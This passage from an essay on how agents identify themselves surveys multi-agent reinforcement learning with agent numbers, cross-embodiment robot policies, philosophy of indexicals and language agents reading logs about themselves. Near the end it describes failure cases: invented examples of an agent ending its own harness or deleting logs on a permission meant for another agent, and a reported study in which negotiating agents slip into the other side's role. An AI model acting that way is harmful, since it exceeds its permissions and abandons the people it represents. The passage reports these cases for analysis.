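The score falls so fast partly because the game rewards only one way of dividing the team. If it rewarded any split with five of the ten agents choosing 0 and the other five choosing 1, there would be 252 winning combinations, and identical policies would win about a quarter of the time. They would still fall short of a perfect score, since no winning combination has all ten agents making the same choice, but in such a task an identifier would improve the score much less than Kuba and colleagues' formula suggests.

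If agents in the original game could play many rounds and remember their own choices, they could choose at random until they won, then repeat their last choice. The first win would take two rounds on average with two agents and 512 with ten. Each agent's record of its own last choice would then serve as an identifier.

Real robots may have trouble keeping such roles apart. Bettini and colleagues had two identical robots swap ends of a corridor wide enough for only one, with recesses in the middle where a robot could wait. In simulation, a shared network without identifiers learned to make one robot give way, but it took about 300 rounds of training, compared with 20 for separate networks. On real robots, the shared network finished only five of ten runs within a minute. The network had no memory and couldn't tell from a robot's position whether it was approaching the middle or leaving it,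 so it had to rely on measured speeds. Errors in those measurements made the robots keep exchanging roles near the recesses. The separate networks did as well on real robots as in simulation.

### Adding a number to the input

Researchers often train a team of agents with one shared network so that it can learn from every agent's experience. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2017) included each agent's number in the network's input so that the agents could still behave differently. In one of their tasks, pursuers on a grid had to surround a fleeing target on all four sides, using commands such as "go north". The pursuers also saw different surroundings, so in many cases they could act differently without the number. For example, a pursuer that sees its target to the east has a reason to go east whatever its number is.

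*Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) proves that this method can always work in principle. If no two agents ever receive the same observation, a single policy can do whatever a set of separate policies would do, because each observation reveals which agent it came from. If observations overlap, attaching the agent's number to each one makes them distinct. Given observation o and number i, the shared policy can then do what agent i's own best policy would do with o.

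They also tried several ways of marking agents in video games, such as adding a chequered pattern to the image for one type of agent. In a game where bankers and prospectors cooperate to collect gold, the ten best settings they found all used a mark. In another, where two identical agents move down the screen, six of the ten best settings used no mark, though the very best setting did use one. This fits the condition if the same move usually suits both identical agents. But the automatic search that produced these results varied many settings at once, so they don't isolate the effect of marking.

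*HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compared the options in two games, one that rewards agents for choosing different actions and one that rewards them for choosing the same action. All the agents could see everyone's previous actions. The table gives average scores over ten training runs.

| Game | Agents | Separate networks | Shared network, no number | Shared network with number |
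|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different actions | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Different actions | 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Same action | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Same action | 16 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The number helped when the agents had to differ, though the shared network still performed far worse than separate ones, but the number made performance worse when the agents had to match. These results are consistent with the condition, which concerns the best possible policy and not how easily training finds it. The best policy for matching could ignore the number, but a network has to learn to ignore it.

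Tessera and colleagues trace the first problem to interference in training. When two agents see the same thing but should act differently, a change to the network that helps one tends to undo what the other has learned. To test this, they removed the observations and gave the network only the agent's number. In the game that rewards different actions, the network did better without observations at every team size. Most tasks need observations, so they proposed a design in which one network uses the agent's number to generate the weights of a second network, which chooses actions from the observations. Over 22 tasks with up to 30 agents, this design performed about as well as the best of six other methods.

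Other work replaces the agent's number or limits its use. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2021) shares a network only among agents with similar abilities and goals. *Capability-Aware Shared Hypernetworks for Flexible Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) makes the policy depend on what each robot can do, and *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links different behaviours to events instead of permanently assigning each one to an agent. In such designs, the input can include what an agent should take into account without identifying the agent.

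### What the number tells the policy

A 2 in the input can be read as "I am robot 2", a *de se* belief, or as something like "choose a move for robot 2", which anyone could do without being robot 2. The second reading would fit if the network ran on a central computer that chose a move for each robot in turn and sent out the commands. The network would do exactly the same calculation there as on robot 2 itself. If an engineer crossed the connections so that the output for robot 2 went to robot 1, robot 1 would do robot 2's job without any change in the calculation.

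The number does more than add another fact about the world. Suppose both robots in the corridor receive a complete plan of the building, showing the position, number and task of every robot in it. Their inputs still match, so the policy might still be serving either one, and it does no better than before. Adding more facts won't help if both robots get the same ones. Lewis's two gods had the same problem. The two inputs need to differ, and the 2 makes them differ because it appears in a place reserved for the number of whichever robot the policy is serving.

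A defender of the indexical claim could call the rule for filling in each robot's number a character, as with the circuit that drove a robot back and forth between two walls. Millikan could again reply that only the software that fills in the number follows this rule. The network just responds to the number, which works like Millikan's active self-name. The engineer could have swapped the labels 1 and 2 before training and the robots would have learned equally well, but if she swaps them afterwards, each robot will try to do the other's job. *Now*, a paper on indexicals in AI, takes a position between these two views. It agrees with Perry that rational action needs indexicality, but locates it in how reasoning and acting interact rather than in the language that represents an agent's beliefs.

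The design with two networks makes it even harder to treat the number as a belief. In its simplest form, the agents share nothing and each robot has its own network. The network in robot 2 never receives a 2. It behaves as robot 2 should because its weights suit robot 2 and someone installed it there. A single network that reads the number could behave the same way. So when the agents need different outputs, the condition requires some difference between them, but an engineer can put that difference in the input, the weights or the wiring.

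## Robot policies that control many bodies

The two robots in the corridor differed only in where they stood and which way they faced. A cross-embodiment policy, a single trained network that controls robots with different bodies, has to work despite much larger differences. One robot may have an arm with six joints, another an arm with seven, and a third four legs and no arm. Researchers build such policies mainly to pool data from many robots, because recordings of any one robot are scarce.

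When no single output suits every body, designers have given the network a label for each robot, built layers into it that only one kind of robot uses, or had the software between the network and the motors adapt its output to each robot. Some have had the network infer which body it controls from a camera image or the robot's recent movements.

### One action format for many arms

*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) collects over a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. It uses data from nine kinds of arm to train two networks, RT-1-X and the much larger RT-2-X. Both take in camera images and a written instruction, but no label identifying the robot.

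The network outputs seven numbers for the end effector, the gripper or hand at the end of the arm. Three give its position, three its angle, and one how far the gripper opens. For each number, the network chooses one of 256 steps, and software for each robot converts that step into a physical quantity. As an invented example, suppose the sideways number runs from −5 to 5 cm on a small arm and from −20 to 20 cm on a large one. Step 192 is three-quarters of the way along, so it moves the small arm 2.5 cm and the large one 10 cm. Each arm's controller works out how to turn the joints.

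O'Neill and colleagues did not make the robots' conventions match. The network's seven output numbers give a position on some robots and a change of position or a speed on others, and the axes can point in different directions. The same numbers can therefore produce very different motions, so the network often has to produce different numbers on different robots for the same request. Apart from the wording of the instruction, only the picture can show which numbers are right, so some internal state must vary with the robot. That state need not be about the arm, because the recordings also differ in their camera positions and surroundings, and the colour of a table could distinguish two robots just as well as the shape of their grippers. An experimenter could test which cue the network uses by putting a different arm at the same table.

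O'Neill and colleagues ran 3,600 trials on six robots. In one test, they gave the Google Robot tasks that appeared in the training data only for a different arm, the WidowX. A network trained on the Google Robot's own data succeeded 27.3 per cent of the time, while RT-2-X, trained on data from all nine arms, succeeded 75.8 per cent of the time. Without the WidowX recordings, RT-2-X succeeded 42.8 per cent of the time. The network could use skills recorded on one body to control another, although nobody had told it how the two bodies corresponded. But pooling data made a smaller network worse at tasks for which the Google Robot already had plenty of data. It scored 92 per cent when trained on that data alone and 73 per cent when trained on everything. RT-2-X scored 91 per cent on the same tasks.

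RT-2-X ran on a cloud service that the robots contacted over a network, so the connection determined whose arm moved.

*VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) describes a newer model that also outputs the pose of the end effector, meaning its position and angle. The researchers trained it on recordings from a UR3, an arm with six joints, then replaced the UR3 with a Flexiv arm, which has seven. Over six tasks, the average success rate was 63.9 per cent on the UR3 and 62.2 per cent on the Flexiv. If there were 30 attempts per task, which would fit these percentages, the difference was three successes in 180. In this test the model received no images from the external camera, the view most likely to show which arm was moving. It may still have been able to tell the arms apart, but it had little need to, because much the same poses were right for both and each arm's controller found joint angles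 that would reach them.

A shared format doesn't always work so well. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) points out that two arms can carry out the same displacement and still behave differently, because different grippers make contact with an object differently. Engineers also have to match the model's outputs to each new robot's controller. A success rate doesn't show how much work this took, so when a policy transfers to a new body, some of the credit may belong to the engineers.

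Another approach is to hide the body from the network. A camera on a robot's wrist always has the gripper in view, so a network trained with one gripper may come to depend on seeing it. Piseno, Tevet and Liu (2026), in *Cloak*, cover that part of the picture with a mask, which their software calculates from the robot's known geometry while the robot is running. They also varied the mask during training, which matters because its outline could itself reveal which gripper is behind it. They report that a model trained on data from a single gripper with two parallel jaws worked, with no further training, on another gripper, another arm and a hand with five fingers. The network needed less information about its body than the unmasked picture would have given it, but the software around it needed more, because one program needed the hand's shape to draw the mask and something had to turn a command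 meant for two jaws into movements of five fingers.

### A learned label for each robot

*X-VLA* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds information about the body instead of hiding it. The system is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and instructions into robot commands. Each source of training data has a label, called a soft prompt, which is a list of numbers that goes into the network with the rest of the input. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them together with the network's weights until the network predicts the recorded movements well.

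The network also receives camera images, an instruction and readings from the robot's joints. It outputs 30 poses for the end effector to pass through over the next four seconds, each with a command to open or close the gripper. The robot's controller then moves the arm through these poses.

Zheng and colleagues first trained on 290,000 recordings from seven set-ups. They built the system up in steps and tested most of the steps on a simulated WidowX, an arm that was not among the seven. Simply training on the mixed data lowered the success rate from 39.6 to 25.0 per cent. A common action format, together with two changes in how they prepared the data, raised it to 50.0. Adding the prompts at a later step raised it from 64.6 to 73.8. These figures may depend on the order of the changes, but here the shared format and better data seem to have mattered more than the prompts.

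The prompts probably helped during training, by stopping the seven sources from interfering with one another. The gain doesn't quite come from telling the network which robot it is driving, because Zheng and colleagues retrained it for the WidowX alone before the test, with a new prompt, so there was no other robot to confuse it with. In the final version, they adjusted the new prompt first, with the rest of the network frozen, and then trained everything together, which raised success from 89.6 to 95.8 per cent.

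The researchers also tested something close to a false label. They retrained a small part of the network for the WidowX while holding the prompt fixed, either at random numbers or at the values learned for a different arm, the UR5. With the random prompt, the network learned more slowly and ended with a lower success rate than with a prompt adapted to the WidowX. The prompt from the UR5, a similar arm, worked better than the random one at first but limited the final result. Because the retrained part of the network could adjust to the wrong label, a stricter test would leave all the weights unchanged, swap the prompts of two robots the network already controls well, and count the failures.

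When Zheng and colleagues plotted the prompts, those for similar hardware lay close together. Two sets of recordings from Franka arms, which differed only in which camera supplied the main view, were intermixed in the plot. A prompt therefore seems to describe a kind of set-up, including its cameras, and any number of UR5 arms in similar set-ups could share one. It is more like the information that the arm is short than like Millikan's active self-name or the entry "host: B", each of which stands for one individual.

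### Separate layers for each kind of body

Robot arms can share an output format because each has something like a hand. A four-legged robot has no gripper to position, so it needs a different kind of output. Doshi, Walke and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Cross-Embodied Learning*, trained a network called CrossFormer on 900,000 recordings from 20 kinds of robot. It takes whatever camera images and joint readings a robot provides, along with a written instruction or a picture of the goal. A shared network processes these inputs, and one of four output layers, called heads, produces the commands.

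| Head | What it outputs at each step | Steps predicted at once | Tests on real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single arm | 7 numbers: change in the gripper's pose, and its opening | 4 | WidowX, 48 trials; Franka, 39 trials |
| Navigation | 2 numbers: a point to move to, relative to the robot | 4 | LoCoBot, 6 trials; Tello, 3 trials |
| Two arms | 14 joint positions | 100 | ALOHA, 20 trials |
| Four legs | 12 joint positions | 1 | Go1, 25 minutes of walking |

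The person running the robot chooses the head. The layout of the input also provides information about the body, as a label would, because it has a fixed place for each type of observation. A picture from a wheeled robot goes into one place and a picture from an arm's wrist camera into another, even if the two look alike. Doshi and colleagues explain that without these fixed places, the network would have to infer the body from the observations. Since some bodies provide similar observations, they say, the input might then need a label at the start.

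If someone chose the wrong head, nothing in the shared part of the network would change, but a four-legged robot would receive 14 numbers for its 12 joints. At this last stage, "knowing which body" is only an engineer's choice of which head's output to use.

Averaged over all the robots, CrossFormer succeeded 73 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for networks trained only on data for the robot being tested. This doesn't show that training on more bodies helps much, because some robots had very few trials, the single-robot networks were smaller, and Doshi and colleagues reported no significant benefit from one robot's data for another. They mainly wanted to show that sharing a network did no harm. CrossFormer also used its navigation head to steer a Tello, a small drone absent from the training data, while the researchers kept it at a constant height. Three trials are too few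 to establish how well this works.

Doshi and colleagues also tested an older policy that uses manually matched action formats for wheeled robots and arms. It exploits the similarity between the view from a moving robot and the view from a moving wrist. In *Pushing the Limits of Cross-Embodiment Learning for Manipulation and Navigation*, Yang, Glossop and colleagues (2024) had trained this policy on data from robots that only drove and arms that stayed in place, and it could then control an arm on a mobile base. But it never succeeded in the later test, where a camera watched a WidowX arm from outside. Doshi and colleagues suspect that it had learned too little from such views. If they are right, its success with the mobile arm may have depended on seeing the scene from the robot's own position.

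NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) has separate input and output layers for each robot. A vision-language model processes the images and the instruction about ten times a second, and a small network specific to the robot converts its joint readings into a list of numbers of standard length. A shared action network combines this list with the vision-language model's output. It starts from random numbers and refines them in four passes into a plan of 16 successive actions, which another small network specific to the robot converts into motor actions. The shared network receives no explicit label identifying the robot, but it could easily acquire one, because the robot's input network can add the same constant to all its readings and the shared network can learn to treat that constant as a label.

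NVIDIA also trained the model on videos of people, which contain no motor commands. A separate program compared frames of each video and produced a code for what had changed between them. Similar codes corresponded to similar movements, such as moving the right arm to the left, across eight kinds of body, including the human body. During training, *GR00T N1* treats these codes as the actions of one more kind of robot. No motors are connected to this extra "robot", so the network learns to produce outputs for a body it will never move.

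Several models from 2026 also keep a part for each body, or try to do without one:

- *Cross-Hand Latent Representation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) has one code for the actions of several robot hands, and a separate decoder that turns the code into movements of each hand. The researchers withheld some tasks for each hand during training, and report that the hands could then perform them with no further training.
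- *EXE* (2026) trains a shared vision-language model first, then attaches an action network that learns the commands of a particular robot.
- *X-DiffVLA* (2026) objects that existing designs typically need a newly tuned head for each body, and proposes a single head for all of them.

A fourth, called ZR-0, bears on whether robots need to put their plans into words. *Training Vision-Language-Action Models with Dense Embodied Chain-of-Thought Supervision* (2026) assumes that different robots can recognise objects and plan tasks in the same way, even though their motor commands differ. During training, ZR-0 writes out its reasoning about the scene and the steps of the task. The part that produces movements has access only to the model's representation of the original input, not to this text, so users can switch off the writing when the robot runs. The paper reports that doing so doesn't reduce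 performance. Learning to write the reasoning may have improved the representations that the robot relies on, but if the text contains a sentence like "I will pick up the cup", that sentence plays no part in moving the arm.

### Working out the body by moving it

A label or a dedicated layer can become wrong when a motor fails or a leg breaks. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a walking policy that receives no description of its body and has to adapt from experience. They generated about 100,000 simulated robots with two or four legs, some on wheels, and varied their proportions, weight and motors. The network keeps up to about 18 seconds of what the robot has sensed and done, including any falls.

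The network's input and output use a single list with places for all the joints that most legged robots have. About 50 times a second, the network outputs a target position for every joint on the list. The robot's software picks out the joints the robot has, and a motor controller drives each one towards its target. The list may contain some information about the body, since a robot without ankles has no readings for the ankle places, but it can't include the robot's weight or leg length.

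In simulation, Liu and colleagues tested ten commercial and research robots that were not in the training data, each in 1,000 environments with rough ground. They measured how far each robot got towards a goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, they trained another policy that received details of the robot's joints and proportions but had a memory of only 64 time steps, or a little over a second. The table gives some of the results.

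| Robot | LocoFormer, from the start | LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | Given body details, short memory | Trained on this robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1, two legs | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| TRON1, two legs, no ankles | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| A1, four legs | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Average of all ten | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

LocoFormer did almost as well on these unfamiliar bodies as policies trained on each robot. The comparison doesn't prove that inferring the details of a body works better than being given them, because the policy with the body details also had a much shorter memory. Separating these effects would require giving the same details to a network with a long memory. On the A1 and the G1, the details were nearly enough by themselves. A long training history on many bodies wasn't enough by itself, since a different type of network trained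 in the same way as LocoFormer averaged only 0.37.

The researchers also changed the bodies of real robots, in some cases while the robots were moving. These were demonstrations, with no count of attempts or failures. When the researchers locked one knee of a four-legged Go2, it tipped forwards, shifted its weight onto the other three legs and was walking again after two or three seconds, although it had never trained with three legs. A robot on stilts took a few unsteady steps before it walked normally. A robot whose lower legs had been cut off stepped on the spot before it began to swing its thighs more widely. The main text says this took seven or eight seconds, but a caption says tens of seconds. A robot standing on two legs without ankle motors fell at its first attempt but walked steadily by its third, because the network still had the record of its falls.

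The best example of information that a fixed label could not have supplied is whether another robot's wheels were working. While the robot was rolling, the researchers disabled its wheels in software. Commands to the wheels no longer had any effect, and the network switched to walking. When the wheels worked again, it went back to rolling. A label identifying the robot as wheeled would have been accurate throughout, so it could not have helped the network choose between rolling and walking.

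*Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* applies some of the same ideas to humanoid robots. It also varies the simulated bodies during training and uses a common format for inputs and outputs, but adds network designs meant to model a robot's shape and dynamics. Its policy falls somewhere between one that is given a description of its body and one that must infer its body's properties.

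### Reading the body off the network's states

Adapting to a body doesn't by itself show that a network represents that body. In Cappelen and Dever's example, a fielder catches a ball without representing how fast a tangent is changing. A walking robot might similarly adapt just by responding to the difference between the movement it commanded and the movement that followed. To find out whether the network also represents the body, someone has to look inside the network.

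Liu and colleagues tracked the average output of the network's second layer in 4,096 simulated runs on four types of humanoid. The outputs were similar for all four types in the first second, but after five seconds they had formed a separate cluster for each. Someone who knew the clusters could therefore tell, at least roughly, which type of body the network was controlling, although nobody had given the network that information. This is more direct evidence than the plot of X-VLA's prompts, which shows the labels that went into the network rather than what the network did with them.

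The clusters could still just reflect differences in recent joint readings. Different bodies move differently, so a layer that only summarised those readings would probably form clusters too. To show that these states guide the robot, an experimenter would have to shift the network's state from one cluster to another and see whether the robot began to walk in a way that suited the other body. If it stumbled as if its legs were longer than they are, that would be good evidence that the state represented the body.

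Even then, the state would distinguish types of body, not individual robots. Two identical robots with the same recent history would have the same state, but in each robot it would concern that robot, as with the corridor robot's single bit.

The network would also correct itself. If an engineer switched it to a robot with longer legs, the new robot would presumably stumble for a few seconds and then walk. Robbie the Robot, with the wrong label on its map, would keep planning its route from the wrong location.

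## When an agent must recognise itself in what it reads

A walking robot's joint readings always come from its own joints, so it never has to check whose they are. A language agent gets much of its information from text, which can come from anywhere and be about anyone. It may read a log that covers ten agents, or a list of the programs running on a computer, and appear in either under a name or a number. Perry argued in 1986 that a thinker need not represent what never varies. The philosophers Jenann Ismael and John Pollock later argued that nobody could build a robot with human-like abilities without giving it a mental "I". These arguments mostly cover different agents, so they conflict less than they seem to.

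### Z-land

Perry's *Thought without Representation* (1986) describes Z-land, whose people never travel and never talk to outsiders. Ismael, in *Me, again*, retells the example. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Z-landers' beliefs about the weather never mention a place. The news is just "rain today".
2. Only the weather in Z-land makes these beliefs true or false, and whatever Z-landers do about the weather, such as taking an umbrella, they do in Z-land.
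3. The place they have information about is therefore always the place where they act on it, so they never need to work out which place a belief concerns.
4. So a belief can be about the weather in Z-land although nothing in the believer's head stands for Z-land.

Perry calls Z-land an unarticulated constituent of these beliefs. *The Myth of Unarticulated Constituents* finds his arguments inconclusive and proposes that "It's raining" leaves the location open. On this view, listeners look for a location only because the effects of rain depend on where it falls. If so, the fourth step misdescribes what Z-landers believe, but it doesn't follow that they have a mental symbol for Z-land. Both sides can give the same explanation of why Z-landers use umbrellas.

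The argument covers any agent whose information and actions always concern the same thing, which can be the agent itself. Examples are the corridor robot with one bit of memory and a language agent alone in its harness. According to Ismael, this would no longer hold in Z-land if people began to travel or to talk to people elsewhere. They would then have to find out where it was raining before they reached for an umbrella. She compares them with a child who uses "mom" as the name of one woman, which works until he leaves the family circle and hears his friends talk about their moms. What he needs to know then depends on his circumstances, and if all sons looked exactly like their mothers, he would need to know very little.

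If the Z-landers added "here" to their reports, they would know that two reports might concern different places, but not whether they did. Ismael says that to combine reports from several places, people need to represent the places explicitly and be able to tell when two reports concern the same one.

### A robot that needs an "I"

Ismael and Pollock, in *So You Think You Exist?*, ask what an engineer would have to put into a robot that could reason as people do. They call "I", "here" and "now" reflexive designators. Such terms refer to something without describing it, much as the red dot on a map picks out a place by being there. Their main argument for "I" has five steps:

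1. Practical reasoning consists of adopting goals, working out how to achieve them, and choosing and carrying out a plan.
2. Many goals are personal, such as relieving one's own hunger, and the agent needs some way to pick itself out in them.
3. A designer could use a description, such as "the first type 17 robot constructed", if it was certain to fit the robot wherever the robot might operate.
4. No description is that safe for a general-purpose robot in unpredictable surroundings.
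5. Such a robot therefore needs a term for itself that doesn't describe it.

A second argument applies even to a robot with no personal goals. To plan, a robot must know what it can do, and if its abilities change, it must learn this from experience. So it must distinguish what it did on purpose from what merely happened to it, and remember the difference. Ismael and Pollock think this requires a part that monitors the robot's attempts and produces outputs of the form "I am trying to do such-and-such".

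Ismael and Pollock say that several simpler agents don't need a term for themselves. These include a chess program that reasons about its moves but can think of "the board" because it is aware of only one, an idle spectator, and a robot for which a built-in description will always be correct. Their most unusual example is an agent that does need such a term. It has cameras fixed in the corners of a room, a computer on the ceiling, and hands that ride around the floor on electric carts. Its images don't show the room from its own position, and it doesn't need a belief about where it is. It finds out which hands it controls by noticing which ones move when it senses its own movements. Ismael and Pollock still credit it with I-beliefs about what it is doing and when it is "hungry" for electricity.

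But Perry's reasoning seems to apply to those beliefs too. The part that monitors attempts reports only the agent's own attempts, so its output could be "trying to close a hand", with no term for whoever is trying. In the same way, a gauge connected to a single battery can report "battery low" without identifying the battery. The argument is more convincing for goals that involve keeping track of several agents. For example, a robot that wants to keep its promises has to distinguish them from other agents' promises.

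Even then, the fifth step doesn't show that the robot needs an indexical. A name such as Millikan's @RM would do, because names don't describe their bearers either. Ismael and Pollock come close to this view when they say that the robot's program most directly needs dedicated symbols that it treats in special ways. They also admit that a built-in description with this role "isn't really functioning descriptively". So they give a good reason to accept the self-representation claim for many sophisticated agents, though not for every agent that acts. They also overlook that a designer doesn't have to find a suitable term in advance, because a software harness can easily give each agent a number when it starts.

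Ismael and Pollock then defend what they call nolipsism, the view that there are no selves. The robot's symbol for itself connects its perceptions, goals and actions, and would do so whether or not it referred to anything. They argue that if the symbol did refer to something, that thing couldn't be the robot's body. One of their examples is a creature with eyes on long stalks, which believes it is located three feet in front of its head, where there may be nothing. The obvious reply is that the creature is wrong about where it is. Ismael and Pollock answer that it couldn't give up this belief without also giving up its beliefs about what is in front of it. But it seems the creature could correct all these beliefs by three feet.

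Their point about how the symbol works doesn't depend on nolipsism. A symbol can guide an agent before anyone has settled exactly what it refers to. This is useful for language agents, since "agent 7" might refer to a conversation, a running program, or whatever currently does agent 7's job.

### Four texts that may mention their reader

Suppose that an agent is building a website and needs to restart the web server. It asks for a list of running processes (an invented example):

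```
PID   PPID   COMMAND
388   201    node agent.js
412   388    node server.js
```

Each process has a number, its PID, and the second column gives the PID of the process that started it. Process 388 is the agent's harness. The command `kill 412` would end only the server, but `pkill node` would end every process called `node`, including the harness. The language model usually runs on another company's computers and wouldn't stop, but nothing would be left to call it again and finish the job. Like Perry in the supermarket, the agent is looking for something that fits a description and doesn't realise that the description also fits part of itself.

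The agent can find its harness's process number by running `echo $PPID`. The shell, the program that runs such commands, replaces `$PPID` with the number of the process that started the shell. In a simple set-up that process is the harness, so the agent gets back 388. Like a relative file path, `$PPID` is an indexical even on Millikan's strict definition. But the shell interprets it, and the model receives only a number, which refers to the same process no matter who reads it, until that process ends.

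A crash that looks like a failure of self-recognition can have another cause. *Background process termination crashes Claude Code in Docker containers* describes a fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. When Claude Code ran in a container, an isolated environment for software, ending a background process also crashed Claude Code, with an exit code that indicates a forced kill. This happened whether Claude decided to end the process or the user pressed a key to end it. Starting the process with `setsid`, which puts it in a separate session, prevented the crash, but Claude Code could no longer monitor the process.

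The report gives only the general explanation that the container was set up wrongly, but the fix suggests that the kill signal was reaching Claude Code as well as its intended target. If so, Claude had chosen the right process, and telling it which process was its own wouldn't have helped.

The next three cases are also invented. Ten agents share a log, and each has instructions to repair its own mistakes. The log contains the line "agent 7 overwrote config.yml at 14:02". Even if nobody has told agent 7 its number, it may recognise itself because its conversation contains the call that overwrote the file at that time. But if the harness has also dropped that call from the conversation to save space, agent 7 can know everything in the log and still not know that it is the one who should act.

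In another system, an agent sends the message "Reply when you have finished" to a list of five agents and waits for five replies. It receives four and keeps waiting, because it is on the list itself and the missing reply is its own.

Suppose an agent opens a file of notes and finds "I have checked the first three invoices". Those invoices don't need checking again, whoever wrote the note. But if the note says "Ben has allowed me to delete old logs", the agent needs to know whether it wrote the note itself. If it takes another agent's permission for its own, it may delete something it had no right to delete.

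Ismael thinks people are safe from this last mistake in their own thinking. We can wrongly treat two "here" thoughts as being about one place, or two "today" thoughts as being about one day, but it is hard to make sense of mistaking someone else's I-thought for one's own. So, she argues, we can treat all our I-thoughts as having the same referent without first knowing what makes someone the same self. Millikan relied on something similar when she pointed out that her own system of thought doesn't include what is in other people's heads.

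Neither point applies to the text a language agent works with, because that text may include sentences in which other agents use "I". A harness normally labels the messages in a conversation, but a shared file may have no labels. The agent then has to work out who wrote "I", as the recipient of an unsigned postcard would. Its internal states might still keep its own thoughts separate from other agents' sentences, but researchers would have to look inside the network to show this.

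### What a name adds

An engineer could try adding the line "Your name is agent 7" to the agent's prompt, or she could change the harness.

| Text | What the line adds | What the harness could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| List of processes | Nothing, unless the processes have agents' names; the agent needs "Your harness is process 388" | Refuse any command that would end the harness |
| Shared log | A match with the name in the log | Send each agent only the mistakes it has to repair |
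| Message to five agents | A match with one name on the list | Leave the sender off the list |
| File of notes | A match, if every note is signed | Keep a separate file for each agent |

An agent may need more than one name, such as a process number for one tool, an address for another and a login for a third, and it has to connect them all with itself. These identifiers can also go out of date. If the harness restarts, the operating system will normally give it a new process number, and a prompt that still contains the old one could lead the agent to protect the wrong program. If a new agent takes over the number 7 tomorrow, today's log entry will be about its predecessor. The new agent can't tell from the number alone whether it should repair the file, because that depends on who is responsible for its predecessor's mistakes.

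The changes to the harness put the agent back in Z-land. If every entry it receives is about its own mistakes, it doesn't have to check whose they are. This works as long as an engineer has foreseen how the agent might come across information about itself. Ismael and Pollock are concerned with agents whose surroundings are harder to predict, and a language agent that can open any file or run any command is closer to that kind.

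These failures show that an agent sometimes needs to recognise itself to act successfully, and that reliable wiring is not enough in those cases. They don't show that an agent must represent itself to act at all. An agent that ends its own harness has still acted, as Perry did when he chased himself round the supermarket.

### Customers that begin to talk like hotels

The line can help only if the agent keeps acting on it. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, tested something close to this by having pairs of language agents negotiate. One agent was a customer and the other was a seller of hotel rooms, cars or industrial supplies. Each had its own tools and private instructions, and they shared only their messages. The researchers paired 22 versions of the customer, counting different reasoning settings, with three versions of the seller, and collected more than 2,500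 conversations.

Sometimes an agent began to speak or make decisions as if it had the other agent's role, which the researchers call echoing. In one conversation, the customer's agent started to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. Messages were routed correctly throughout, since the proposal reached the hotel's agent as a message from the customer, but the customer's agent was no longer looking after the customer's interests.

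Echoing rates ranged from 5 to 70 per cent, depending on the model. Across the three kinds of negotiation, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate ranged from 64 to 73 per cent and GPT-5's from 2 to 10 per cent. GPT-4o echoed in 58 per cent of car sales but only 17 per cent of supply negotiations. Agents playing customers echoed more often than those playing sellers, possibly because training gives models more practice in representing a business. On average, echoing began between the seventh and eighth turns. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be out of date, but they show that telling an agent its role doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep to it.

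Every prompt told the customer agent its role. In the hotel test, the shortest version was "You are a customer agent booking a hotel room". A longer one told the agent to act like someone who needed a room, and the longest added that it represented only the customer and wasn't responsible for the hotel's success. The additions helped some models a little, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in 64 to 73 per cent of conversations across the three versions. Letting models reason before they replied also made little difference. They echoed in about 33 per cent of conversations with reasoning, regardless of the amount, and in 37.7 per cent without it.

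Requiring each agent to fill in a field for its own role before writing its message seemed to help much more. The harness removed this field and passed on only the message. Echoing fell to about 9 per cent, but the researchers tried this only with GPT and Claude Sonnet models, because the Gemini models couldn't combine tools with the required format. Since this left out the model that echoed most, we can't measure the improvement by comparing the 9 per cent with the averages for all models.

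Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether echoing had occurred. It agreed with human judges on 91.1 per cent of a sample of 150 conversations, and some of the disagreements may be its mistakes. It judged only the 93.2 per cent of conversations that ended in a deal, so someone who counted only completed deals would have missed the echoing.

### Asking an agent who it is

Perrier and Bennett, who had argued that language model agents aren't normal agents, tried to measure how stable an agent's identity is. In *Agent Identity Evals* (2025), Perrier and Bennett gave agents built on GPT-4o-mini a profile with a name, a role and other details, and then questioned them. One of their five measures, identifiability, asks whether an agent can correctly give its name and role:

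identifiability = (number of answers close enough to the reference description) / (number of answers)

An answer is "close enough" if its distance from the description, measured by software that compares their meanings, is below a set limit. The agents scored 0 in all five experiments, but Perrier and Bennett warn that this doesn't show a total lack of identity, and that a less strict measure might give a different result. For example, if the limit is 0.10 and all five of an agent's answers are at a distance of 0.12, the agent scores 0, just as it would if it had claimed to be someone else each time.

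Another measure, continuity, is easier to interpret. It tests whether an agent remembers what it was told about itself. For example, a tester might tell an agent "Your assigned ID is 2934" and ask for the ID three turns later. The agents scored perfectly in three of the five experiments and scored 0 in the other two. But a perfect score doesn't show that an agent would recognise 2934 as itself in a log, which it would need to do to repair its own mistake.

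Perrier and Bennett also had the agents fill in plans, such as a guide to fixing a home Wi-Fi connection, while another model inserted distracting text. Agents sometimes planned well even with an identifiability score of 0. One would expect this if the task didn't depend on who the agent was, since the right steps for fixing Wi-Fi are the same for every agent. In one experiment, the agents' plans were better without notes from an earlier session, though their persistence scores were perfect with and without them.

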